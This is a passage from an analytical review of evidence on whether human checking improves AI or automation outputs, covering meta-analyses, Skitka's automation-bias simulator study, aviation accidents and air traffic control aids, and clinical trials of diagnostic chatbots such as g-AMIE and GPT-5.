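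The choice of tasks may be a bigger problem. Researchers often pick tasks that are easy to score and take online participants only a few minutes. They may also pick tasks they know the AI does well. Two thirds of the effect sizes in the 2024 paper come from comparisons in which the AI did better than people. If researchers had chosen more tasks that people do better, the overall average might have been positive.

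Comparing the combination with the better of two measured scores also makes the test slightly too strict. When a human and an AI are about equally good, the higher score tends to be inflated by chance, and the combination has to beat that inflated score. This hardly matters when one is much better than the other.

Most of the newer research doesn't measure whether the human adds anything to the AI. Fewer than 9% of the effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* have an AI-alone arm, and these come from 54 of the 451 experiments. Those 54 may involve different tasks or tools from the other experiments, so the −0.35 might not apply to the others.

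Neither average covers months or years of use. In a short experiment, a checker has little time to get bored or lose her own skill, but also little time to learn where the tool tends to fail, so longer use could make the results better or worse. The period each paper covers also starts too late to include the older research on imperfect automation, which has its own syntheses.

### What the average means for one clinic or school

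In both papers, results vary between experiments far more than chance would explain. I² is the percentage of this variation that comes from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. In the 2024 paper, it was 97.7% for the comparison with the better partner and 93.8% for the comparison with unaided people. In *AutoAnalysis*, it was 93.8% and 92.9%, respectively.

The standard deviation of the true effects shows how large the differences between them are, which I² does not. In the 2024 comparison with the better partner, it was about 1.09, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9, and the combination would beat both partners in roughly 42% of settings, even though it loses on average. Similarly, 140 of the 315 raw effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks (44%) were positive.

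The gain over unaided people is more dependable, but by the same calculation, people would do worse with AI than without it in about one setting in six. A school could not tell from the average gain of 0.64 alone whether it was one of those settings.

Knowing whether people or the AI perform better alone is a limited guide to whether combining them will help. Among the experiments pooled in 2024 in which the AI was better alone, I² was still 98.1%, and the same calculation suggests that the combination would beat the AI in about three settings out of ten. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work and recommends randomised experiments that compare people, AI and the two together. For a clinic with enough patients, such an experiment on its own cases would be more useful than either average.

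### Clinicians with AI, clinicians without AI, and AI alone

Medical meta-analyses mostly find that AI helps clinicians, though often by less than the general averages suggest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the combination rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. AI helped more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* calls the less successful alternative a sequential hand-off. This finding somewhat weakens the argument that a checker should form her own view before seeing the AI's. But clinicians who see both at once may follow the AI more often, which would help whenever the AI was better than the clinician.

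*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pools results for AI alone, unaided readers and readers with AI. AI alone found 89% of fractures, unaided readers 83% and readers with AI 88%. Specificity was 92% for AI alone and 93% for both groups of readers. This looks like augmentation without synergy, because readers with AI found more fractures than unaided readers but did only about as well as AI alone. The evidence is weak, however. Only three studies tested readers with AI, compared with 29 for AI alone and seven for unaided readers, so the three groups of results involve different patients and different software. The interval for the share of fractures that unaided readers found, 71% to 91%, also includes the figures for the other two groups.

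An article in Medical Economics goes further than the evidence when it concludes from the 2024 meta-analysis that adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task. By the article's count, at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, so most may have been in other fields, and the 2024 averages measure task performance, not what happened to patients. The fracture studies don't show an obvious loss from adding a reader, although three studies couldn't rule one out.

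For some diagnoses, it isn't clear whether the human or the AI is stronger. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 11 prospective studies in which dermatologists recognised 78.6% of melanomas and AI alone about 80%. The 2024 averages go in opposite directions depending on which is stronger, so they give little guidance when the two are this close.

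Other medical meta-analyses compare clinicians only with and without AI:

- *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025) covers 498 physicians in 15 studies of large language models and finds a small gain, with g = 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). The average in *AutoAnalysis* may be higher partly because it also counts gains in speed and creative quality.
- In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87% across 23 studies, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.
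- Lyu and colleagues (2026) found no significant overall improvement when readers had AI help with breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up a three-dimensional image.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* doesn't calculate an average, because the studies it reviews differed too much in their patients, readers and measures. In the X-ray studies, AI help raised readers' sensitivity by 3.6 to 13 percentage points. That range is probably more useful to a hospital than a single average.

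*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pools 17 studies of draft approval, in which clinicians reviewed and edited notes that an AI had written. AI drafts cut documentation time by 0.72 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.99), even though clinicians had to check them. The studies again varied widely (I² = 93.3%), and there were signs of publication bias. Documentation time also doesn't measure whether clinicians caught the errors in the drafts, and some of the time saved could come from checking them too little.

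## Flight simulator experiments and flight records

Skitka reported to NASA on an experiment with students in a simulated cockpit. The experimenters decided in advance which events the automated aid would get wrong, so the experiment shows how people perform both when a tool is right and when it is wrong.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

Skitka and her collaborators tested 80 students, half with the aid and half without. After two practice runs, each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. Keeping the symbol on its moving target with a joystick took most of the student's attention. Meanwhile, she had to respond to 100 events by pressing the right button. In 22 of them she passed a marker on the map, in 56 a single gauge went into its red zone, and in 22 several gauges did so together. If she didn't respond to a gauge within ten seconds, it returned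 to normal and the event counted as missed.

The aid prompted students correctly on 88 events, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Correct responses, 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
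| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |

Students with the aid got about five more events right overall, gaining 11 where the aid was right and losing 6 where it was wrong. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

The abstract of the published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), says that students without the aid did better than students with it "on a monitoring task". This is true of the six unannounced events, which measure monitoring because both groups had to spot them for themselves, but not of the 100 events together. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the aid did harm overall.

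The NASA report also seems to contain an error. In its discussion, Skitka puts accuracy on the six unannounced events at 97% without the aid and 65% with it. But students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, so they caught 59%. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the 1999 article, gives figures that fit the averages better: students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. The report's 65% is probably this second error rate, mislabeled as accuracy. The averages themselves are consistent. Students with the aid caught 3.56 unannounced events and resisted 2.08 wrong instructions, and the total of 5.64 equals the difference between their overall score and their score on the other 88 events.

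The experiment had no AI-alone arm, but the aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right if it had pressed the buttons itself. On average, the students corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 errors and got wrong 4.97 of the 88 events it would have got right. In the draft-approval formula, these are a correction rate of 47% and a false-correction rate of 5.6%. The students' supervision therefore added only about two thirds of an event. Some of the losses may not have been false corrections, since a student busy with the joystick could have been too slow to respond.

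The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so overestimating it doesn't seem to explain their errors. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81%. Its instructions were right about 94% of the time, but they guessed 82%. Students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was fairly strong (0.66). Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors. At one point Skitka concludes the opposite, that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the negative correlations in the report don't support this.

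The aid also did not free up attention for flying. Students with it tracked the target no better than the others and found the work just as hard. By contrast, in a simulator study that Bainbridge cited, an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit. But an autopilot takes over the steering, while Skitka's aid only told students which button to press and left them to steer.

### How unreliable an aid can be before it stops paying

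Skitka doesn't calculate how often the aid could have failed before students were better off without it, but the averages allow a rough estimate. Where the aid was right, students with it got 94.4% of events and students without it 81.6%. Where the aid was wrong, the figures were 47% and 98.6%. Let q be the share of events on which the aid is wrong. If people behaved the same way at every value of q, the two groups would score equally when

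0.944(1 − q) + 0.47q = 0.816(1 − q) + 0.986q

which gives q ≈ 0.20. With 12 faulty events in 100 the aid was worth having, and with more than about 20 it would not have been.

Students without the aid got nearly all of the 12 faulty events right but only 82% of the rest, although they had no way of telling the two apart. The scoring probably explains much of this difference. On an unannounced event, any response counted as noticing it, even the wrong button, while on the other events only a correct response counted. Some of the wrong instructions also reported that a gauge was in the red zone when it wasn't. The right response was then to do nothing, which a student who never received the instruction would do anyway.

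If students without the aid had scored 81.6% on everything, the break-even error rate would rise to about 27%. That is probably too high, because the lenient scoring helped both groups on the unannounced events. A fair estimate seems to be between 20% and 27%, which means the aid would have to be right 73% to 80% of the time to break even.

Counting events also treats them as equally important. In this experiment, even at its actual reliability, the aid would no longer reduce total harm if an error on an event where the aid failed did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an event where it worked. In a real cockpit the ratio could be far higher, for example if the aid is good at reminding pilots to make routine radio calls but occasionally fails to announce an engine fire. It could also be lower if the events the aid misses tend to be trivial.

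In a 2007 synthesis of experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be for people to do better with it than without it. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, describes the method. Wickens and Dixon drew 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid, could see all the raw information the aid used, and knew it could be wrong. They scored each comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of ±2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

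Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each difference in standard deviations, a better measure than a score based on significance, which depends heavily on how many people took part. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mainly those without a usable comparison with unaided people, and added three others, for a total of 12 studies and 34 comparisons. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%.

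Although 65% and 70% are close, Rein and colleagues' data are a thin basis for a general rule. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid in any comparison, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossover to estimate. At the other extreme, two comparisons from an artificial visual search task showed benefits of about six standard deviations.

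Skitka's experiment has little influence on this analysis. Rein and colleagues entered the 1999 article with an effect of zero, which they marked as an estimate based on incomplete data. The overall scores in the NASA report would give a benefit of about 0.5 standard deviations. Rein and colleagues report that adjusting or removing estimates based on incomplete data makes no meaningful difference to their results.

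There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a single crossover exists. Someone who follows an aid blindly is as accurate as the aid, so the crossover for her is her own accuracy without it. In Skitka's experiment that would be 84%, but because the students did some checking, they could have done as well with a slightly less accurate aid. An aid that is right 65% of the time could help greatly on a task that people get right only half the time, but it would be useless on a task they rarely fail, unless it saved them effort.

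The estimate from Skitka's data assumed that people would rely on a worse aid as much as they relied on this one. If they relied on it less, the aid could fail more often before it did any harm. But people seem to adjust too little. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* summarises earlier experiments in which people depended less on an aid as its reliability fell, but could still depend on it when its reliability was below about 75%, even where they would have done better to ignore it.

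### What "70% reliable" leaves out

Rein and colleagues did their analysis because the FAA wanted to know whether a tool called Conflict Probe was good enough to put on a controller's main radar display. Conflict Probe predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, which aircraft will come too close to each other. Controllers generally thought it gave far too many false alerts.

Whether the tool's reliability was above or below the crossover depended on how its correct answers were counted. Most pairs of aircraft never come near each other, and the tool correctly gives no alert for them. When Rein and colleagues counted a large set of these pairs as correct answers, the tool's reliability was above 72%, the top of their interval. When they counted none of them, it was below 39%, the bottom of the interval. They concluded that only controllers could say which pairs should count, because some pairs, such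 as one aircraft over Boston and another over Miami, are so far apart that nobody needs a tool to rule out a collision.

An experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues, one of the 12 in the analysis, shows that a high reliability figure can be misleading. One of its aids was 95% reliable, but it caught only 40% of the targets, and only 40% of its alerts were genuine. Targets must therefore have appeared about 4% of the time, so an aid that never gave an alert would have been right 96% of the time. People still did better with the aid than without it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Its alerts evidently gave them useful information that the reliability figure doesn't capture.

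Two aids with the same reliability can also fail in opposite ways. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested two warning systems, each 60% reliable, on students who were also doing other flying tasks. One system caught every problem but raised many false alarms, and students using it did worse than unaided students by more than two standard deviations. The other raised no false alarms but caught only 20% of problems, and its effects ranged from a loss of 1.0 standard deviation to a gain of 0.4. Frequent false alarms interrupt other work, and people may start ignoring the alarm even when it is right.

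But an experiment with certified air traffic controllers, also in the FAA's tables, suggests the opposite. An aid that caught every conflict, but with a quarter of its alerts false, helped them moderately (0.49 standard deviations), while one that never gave a false alert but missed a third of conflicts made almost no difference (0.07). Across all the studies, Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between an aid's false alarm rate and how much it helped. How much a false alarm harms performance presumably depends on how long it takes to dismiss and what else the person should be doing.

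### Routine gains and losses when the automation fails

Aids also differ in how much of the job they do. A warning light alerts the pilot to a problem, a more automated system also recommends a response, and a fully automated one carries it out. Experiments that compare such degrees of automation on the same task mostly show that as the automation does more, people do better in ordinary conditions but worse if it suddenly breaks down and they have to take over.

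Rank correlations measure this trade-off on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that every step up in automation goes with better performance. The correlation with routine performance averaged 0.51 over 16 experiments. Nine experiments also measured performance when people had to go back to doing the task by hand. Here the correlation was −0.34, meaning that people tended to do worse if the task had been more automated.

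The trade-off was strongest in the six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or interprets information with automation that also chooses the action. There, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. One explanation is that choosing an action keeps a person familiar with the situation. For example, an air traffic controller who has just worked out how to separate two aircraft knows where they are, but may not know if they only accepted the automation's solution.

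These averages come from small numbers of experiments, most of them with students, and from rankings based on statistical significance, which ignore the size of each effect. They also concern automation that stops completely, when the operator usually knows that she has to take over. Skitka's aid kept working but was occasionally wrong, so the student had to notice the error before she could respond. A reviewer of AI drafts is much more often in the student's position.

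### Professional pilots and controllers

Professional pilots checked no more carefully than students in a laboratory in an experiment described by Aviation Today, despite having more training and more at stake. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the message on the main alert display. During the flight the display showed a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

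Every pilot in that experiment had the alert display, so the results don't show what they would have done without it. Aviation Today briefly mentions a study by other researchers that did make this comparison. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose electronic checklist sensed the state of the aircraft. Aviation Today also suggests that pilots may follow the computer because they doubt themselves, rather than because they trust it. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that she has missed something the computer has caught. If so, telling her that computers make mistakes won't help much, because she lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the aircraft is doing.

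Air traffic control is a useful comparison because experienced controllers can detect conflicts between aircraft without an aid. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave such controllers a tool that predicted conflicts in simulated traffic where controllers shared decisions with pilots. When the tool was reliable, controllers performed better and reported less mental workload than they did without it. In a second experiment, the tool was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. This resembles Skitka's result, although a single conflict can't show how often a tool would have to fail before controllers were better off without it.

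Tools that also suggest how to resolve a conflict have had mixed results. In one simulation, such a tool improved conflict resolution by nearly 14% over manual control and cut workload almost by half. In another, twelve certified controllers solved potential conflicts quickly with one, but their workload and the time and distance aircraft flew through their sector did not change.

Recent experiments more often compare one aid with another. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested 192 people in a simulated control task. Some had an aid that highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left them to resolve the conflicts, some had automation that resolved conflicts for them, and others had both. The automation failed once in every group.

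Highlighting helped people supervise the automatic resolver as long as the highlighting was correct. When only the resolver failed, people with both tools noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with the resolver alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But when the highlighting failed as well, their miss rate was 15 points higher than that of people with the resolver alone. People with only the highlighting did worst when it failed, with a miss rate 42 points higher than that of people with only the resolver.

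This last result conflicts with the rule that people cope better with failures when the automation does less. Bowden and colleagues think that participants had come to rely on the highlighting to know where to look. An aid that only points things out leaves every decision to the person, but if she looks only where it points, she makes no decision about the rest of the screen. A second layer of software can therefore make human checking better or worse, depending on whether it is likely to fail at the same moment as the first. The two layers will probably fail together if they use the same radar data or the same prediction of where an aircraft is going.

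All four groups had some automation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught these conflicts more often without it. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* likewise compares two conflict-avoidance displays with each other. Such work helps a designer choose between aids but doesn't show whether an air traffic service needs one.

Researchers have also begun to study AI that does the controller's job. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) is about how to test such agents under a regulated assessment framework. If researchers could give the agents the same assessments as human controllers, they would have the AI-alone score they have lacked so far, and could compare it with the scores for controllers with and without help.

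### One pilot or two

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and each is supposed to notice the other's mistakes as well as the autopilot's. Proposals to fly with a single pilot would replace that check with automation.

NASA and the FAA had airline pilots fly normal flights and handle system failures in a high-fidelity simulator, with either one or two pilots in the cockpit. Pilots flying alone had a much higher workload and rated both safety and their own performance as worse, but they still dealt with the failures. This is only weak evidence in favour of single pilots, because airline accidents are so rare that a crew arrangement could be many times more dangerous than today's without causing a single crash in a simulator study.

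The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, studied a milder proposal in which two pilots take off and land together but one rests during the cruise. It concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included that the remaining pilot might fall ill or doze off, and that nobody would be there to cross-check her actions. A resting pilot called back in an emergency would also have to make sense of the situation while still waking up.

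Both studies show what a second person adds in a cockpit that is already highly automated, but neither compares pilots with and without automation. The second person's contribution includes sharing the work and replacing a colleague who collapses, as well as checking. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, adding a second student did not reduce omission errors. Students who have just met do not represent a trained airline crew well, but the result is a reason not to assume that two people catch twice as many errors as one.

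### What accident records can show

Accident records cover years of ordinary flying, which simulators can't reproduce. Ground proximity warning systems seem to have improved safety a great deal. They sound an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, and US regulators required them on airliners from the mid-1970s. The early systems measured the height directly below the aircraft, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. Versions that compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map became standard around 2000. Over these decades, accidents in which a crew flew an airliner with no mechanical fault into the ground became much rarer.

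The warnings very likely contributed to this improvement, but it is unclear how much. Over the same years, airliners got more accurate navigation, controllers got their own low-altitude alarms, airports improved their approach procedures, and airlines changed how they trained crews. Newer aircraft tended to get several of these improvements at once. A fall in the accident rate after an alarm was introduced therefore combines their effects with the alarm's, and no similar fleet went without the alarm for comparison.

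Collision avoidance systems, which tell the pilots of two converging aircraft to climb or descend, are also hard to evaluate by counting collisions, because collisions between airliners were already very rare when the systems were introduced. If a country averaged one collision every ten years, there would be a 37% chance of no collisions in the decade after a new system was introduced, even if it did nothing. People would probably still credit the system.

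Investigations of single accidents show in detail how checking failed. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco, hit a seawall short of the runway and broke apart. Three of the 307 people on board died. During the approach, the pilot flying had unknowingly put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. Three pilots, one of them an instructor, were in the cockpit with the airspeed displayed in front of them, but it fell more than 30 knots below the target before they reacted, too late to climb away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the causes included the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed, mismanagement of the descent and delay in abandoning the landing.

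This is an omission error similar to those in Skitka's experiment. The crew expected the automation to hold the speed, and nobody checked that it was until very late. The accident also shows that having the authority to intervene, the right information and an additional observer may not be enough to catch an error in time.

Overruling an aid that was right can also cause an accident. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The collision avoidance system had signalled one crew to climb and the other to descend. A controller, unaware of this, had told the first crew to descend, and they followed the controller. In the terms used for draft approval, this was a false correction. Regulators afterwards stressed the rule that crews should follow the system when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

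The San Francisco and Überlingen accidents don't show how common such errors are, although the first alone might suggest that pilots should trust automation less and the second that they should trust it more. Investigators study the flights that crashed, but there is usually no comparable investigation when a pilot notices that the airspeed is low and pushes the throttle forward. Accident files also leave out the flights on which the automatic throttle kept the speed up while the crew were distracted. To estimate a correction rate, researchers need the total number of errors the automation made, including those that crews caught in time.

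Airlines could recover some of this from flight data recorders, which also log uneventful flights. But a recorder doesn't show what the same crew would have done without the automation, and crews don't choose at random when to use it. If they tend to fly by hand in good weather, manual flying will look safer than it is. A simulator can remove this problem by giving each pilot the same trouble with and without the automation. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, giving 20 airline pilots a gradual engine failure or a build-up of ice in a moving-base simulator.

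## Simulated patients and archived images

Medicine, like aviation, uses simulations to test people. In an objective structured clinical examination, an actor plays a patient from a script, so every candidate meets the same illness and the examiners know the right diagnosis. Researchers similarly use acted patients, written case descriptions (vignettes) and archived scans to compare doctors with and without AI on identical cases.

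### AI drafts and human drafts under the same reviewer

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested draft approval with 60 acted cases. Their system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that interviews the patient by text chat but must not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. It then writes a clinical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician reads the note and draft alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or treatment recommendation without the physician's approval, so the physician is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

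Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision). The humans worked without AI but under the same rules. They took the history, did not give the patient a diagnosis, and wrote a note and a message for the reviewer. The 20 reviewers had a median of 12 years' experience and didn't know who had done each interview. Another 19 physicians then rated the results.

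| Share of the 60 cases | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

A language model judged whether the top diagnosis matched the script. The independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher than those of either human group, so the result doesn't depend only on the automatic scoring.

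An experienced physician reviewed the drafts in all three arms, so the trial compares the results of supervised AI with those of supervised humans. It has no arm in which an experienced physician interviews patients without AI or supervision, so it can't rule out that the reviewers would have done better than all three groups if they had interviewed the patients themselves.

The human clinicians were also at a disadvantage. Physicians usually form a diagnosis while they ask questions, and they're used to telling the patient what they think. In this trial they had to withhold their opinions in a typed conversation, without training in the procedure. Even so, 28% of the early-career physicians' interviews contained medical advice, compared with 10% of g-AMIE's and 8% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. The early-career physicians also asked about only 40% of the warning signs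 on the examiners' checklist, compared with 64% for g-AMIE. Vedadi and colleagues call the procedure "AI-centric" and say the results don't measure how good these clinicians are in practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. However, the trial didn't time full consultations, so the comparison figure comes from an earlier study of AMIE. Typing may also be slower than talking, which would make the saving over an ordinary appointment smaller. The physician saves time because somebody else does the interview, not because AI drafts are easy to check; reviewers were slightly quicker with the human drafts, which were shorter. With g-AMIE, no other clinician has to spend time on the interview.

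### What the reviewers' edits changed

The independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing, so the trial does compare the AI's drafts with the same drafts after review. The difference is the contribution of supervision, S − A.

The edits improved the AI's list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases (6.7%), worsened it in 13 (21.7%) and did not change its rating in the other 43. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time, so chance is a possible but weak explanation. In treatment plans, edits tended to make the AI's choice of tests worse and its follow-up recommendations better.

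Edits to the human drafts generally improved the diagnoses. The formula for draft approval predicts this pattern, since a reviewer of better drafts has fewer errors to fix and more chances to introduce them. Vedadi and colleagues mention another possible explanation, regression towards the mean. A very high first rating is probably partly luck, so a second rating will tend to be lower even if the edit changed nothing important. The AI's notes started with the highest ratings, so their ratings could fall the most from this effect.

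The raters may also have been wrong about the reviewers' edits. Many edits shortened the AI's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for preferring one diagnosis to another. A busy colleague might prefer the shorter note, but someone grading it for completeness would mark it down. The reviewers had no training in the task, and in interviews they complained that they had too few ways to contact patients or send them for more urgent care. However, the raters also thought that reviewers had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of g-AMIE cases, which is hard to explain by a preference for long notes.

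So the study gives some reason to doubt that an experienced physician's edits will improve a strong AI's diagnoses on average. It gives much less reason to think that review is useless for safety, which depends heavily on rare, serious mistakes. Sixty cases are too few to study those. If an AI made a dangerous mistake once in 200 patients, a trial of this size would have a 74% chance of including none, and it then couldn't show whether a reviewer would catch one.

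The ratings also count every change in a diagnosis list equally. With 4 improvements and 13 losses, review would still reduce total harm if the average improvement prevented more than 3.25 times as much harm as the average loss caused. That is plausible if reviewers mostly delete useful detail but occasionally stop something dangerous. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Before-and-after ratings of the diagnoses also capture little of the reviewers' other work. About one in eight of g-AMIE's notes contained some invented or misremembered detail, no worse than the human notes, and Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected such details. Reviewers also often added advice to seek more urgent care, and in 4 of the 60 cases they didn't send the AI's message at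 all.

### Physicians with a chatbot

The best-known trial of a chatbot as a diagnostic adviser tested GPT-4 in late 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. They randomly assigned the physicians to have either the usual sources alone, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, or those sources plus GPT-4. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

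The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves a modest one plausible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial doesn't show why physicians with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 for the AI-alone test, while the physicians got no training in how to use it. Nearly all the physicians with access used it at least once, but they weren't required to use it on every case. A physician might therefore have scored below GPT-4 because she didn't ask it, asked it badly, or rejected a good answer. Only the last is a failure of checking. The AI-alone score is also based on just 18 answers, three for each vignette, and the confidence interval for its advantage over physicians without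 GPT-4 runs from 2 to 30 points.

Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to argue that a model should diagnose without a physician. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in every vignette. In a clinic, somebody has to get those facts from a patient who may be confused, frightened or mainly worried about something else.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. At least three more have followed, and physicians scored higher with AI in all of them.

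In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4 on the same vignettes, with the same scoring. This time the physicians saw a demonstration and were told to paste the whole case into the chatbot, which then compared its assessment with theirs. They scored 85% when they consulted it from the start and 82% when they answered by themselves first. Physicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the abstract). The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who consulted the AI second, so part of their improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. Still, the results suggest that much of the problem in the earlier trial was how physicians used the chatbot.

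The customised chatbot was instructed to assess the case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that her answer influenced it anyway. If so, its agreement with her was weaker evidence that she was right than it appeared.

GPT-4 also seems to have helped with treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases, half of the physicians with GPT-4 and half without. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) but spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time.

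A trial with a newer model shows more clearly that some of the AI's accuracy is lost when doctors make the final diagnosis. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, to diagnose difficult kidney cases. Doctors without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time. Doctors who answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion reached 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

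On 178 occasions, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctor switched to a right answer on 85 of them (48%) and stayed wrong on the other 93. If the task were approving GPT-5's drafts, those 93 would count as false corrections, because the doctor submitted a wrong answer with a right one on the screen. Interface problems can't explain them, because every doctor in this group saw the suggestion automatically.

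The opposite mistake was probably less rare in this trial than reported. Bentegeac and colleagues report that 1 of 69 right first answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was right too and couldn't have misled anybody. The percentages in the paper imply about 270 answers in the AI group, and 25.4% of those were right at first, so about 69 answers were right at first regardless of what GPT-5 suggested. Among doctors who saw wrong advice, the share who gave in to it could be several times higher than 1 in 69. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in using AI.

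Before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who never got any help. Chance may have put weaker doctors in the AI group, or perhaps they tried less hard on the first answer because they knew that help was coming. Comparing the same doctors before and after the suggestion gives a gain of 32 points, while comparing the two groups gives 20. If the doctors did try less hard at first, the 32-point figure overstates the benefit.

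Bentegeac and colleagues also describe a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians took a course in using AI beforehand. The physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The training and the low starting score may both have contributed to this large gain.

### How radiologists weigh a prediction

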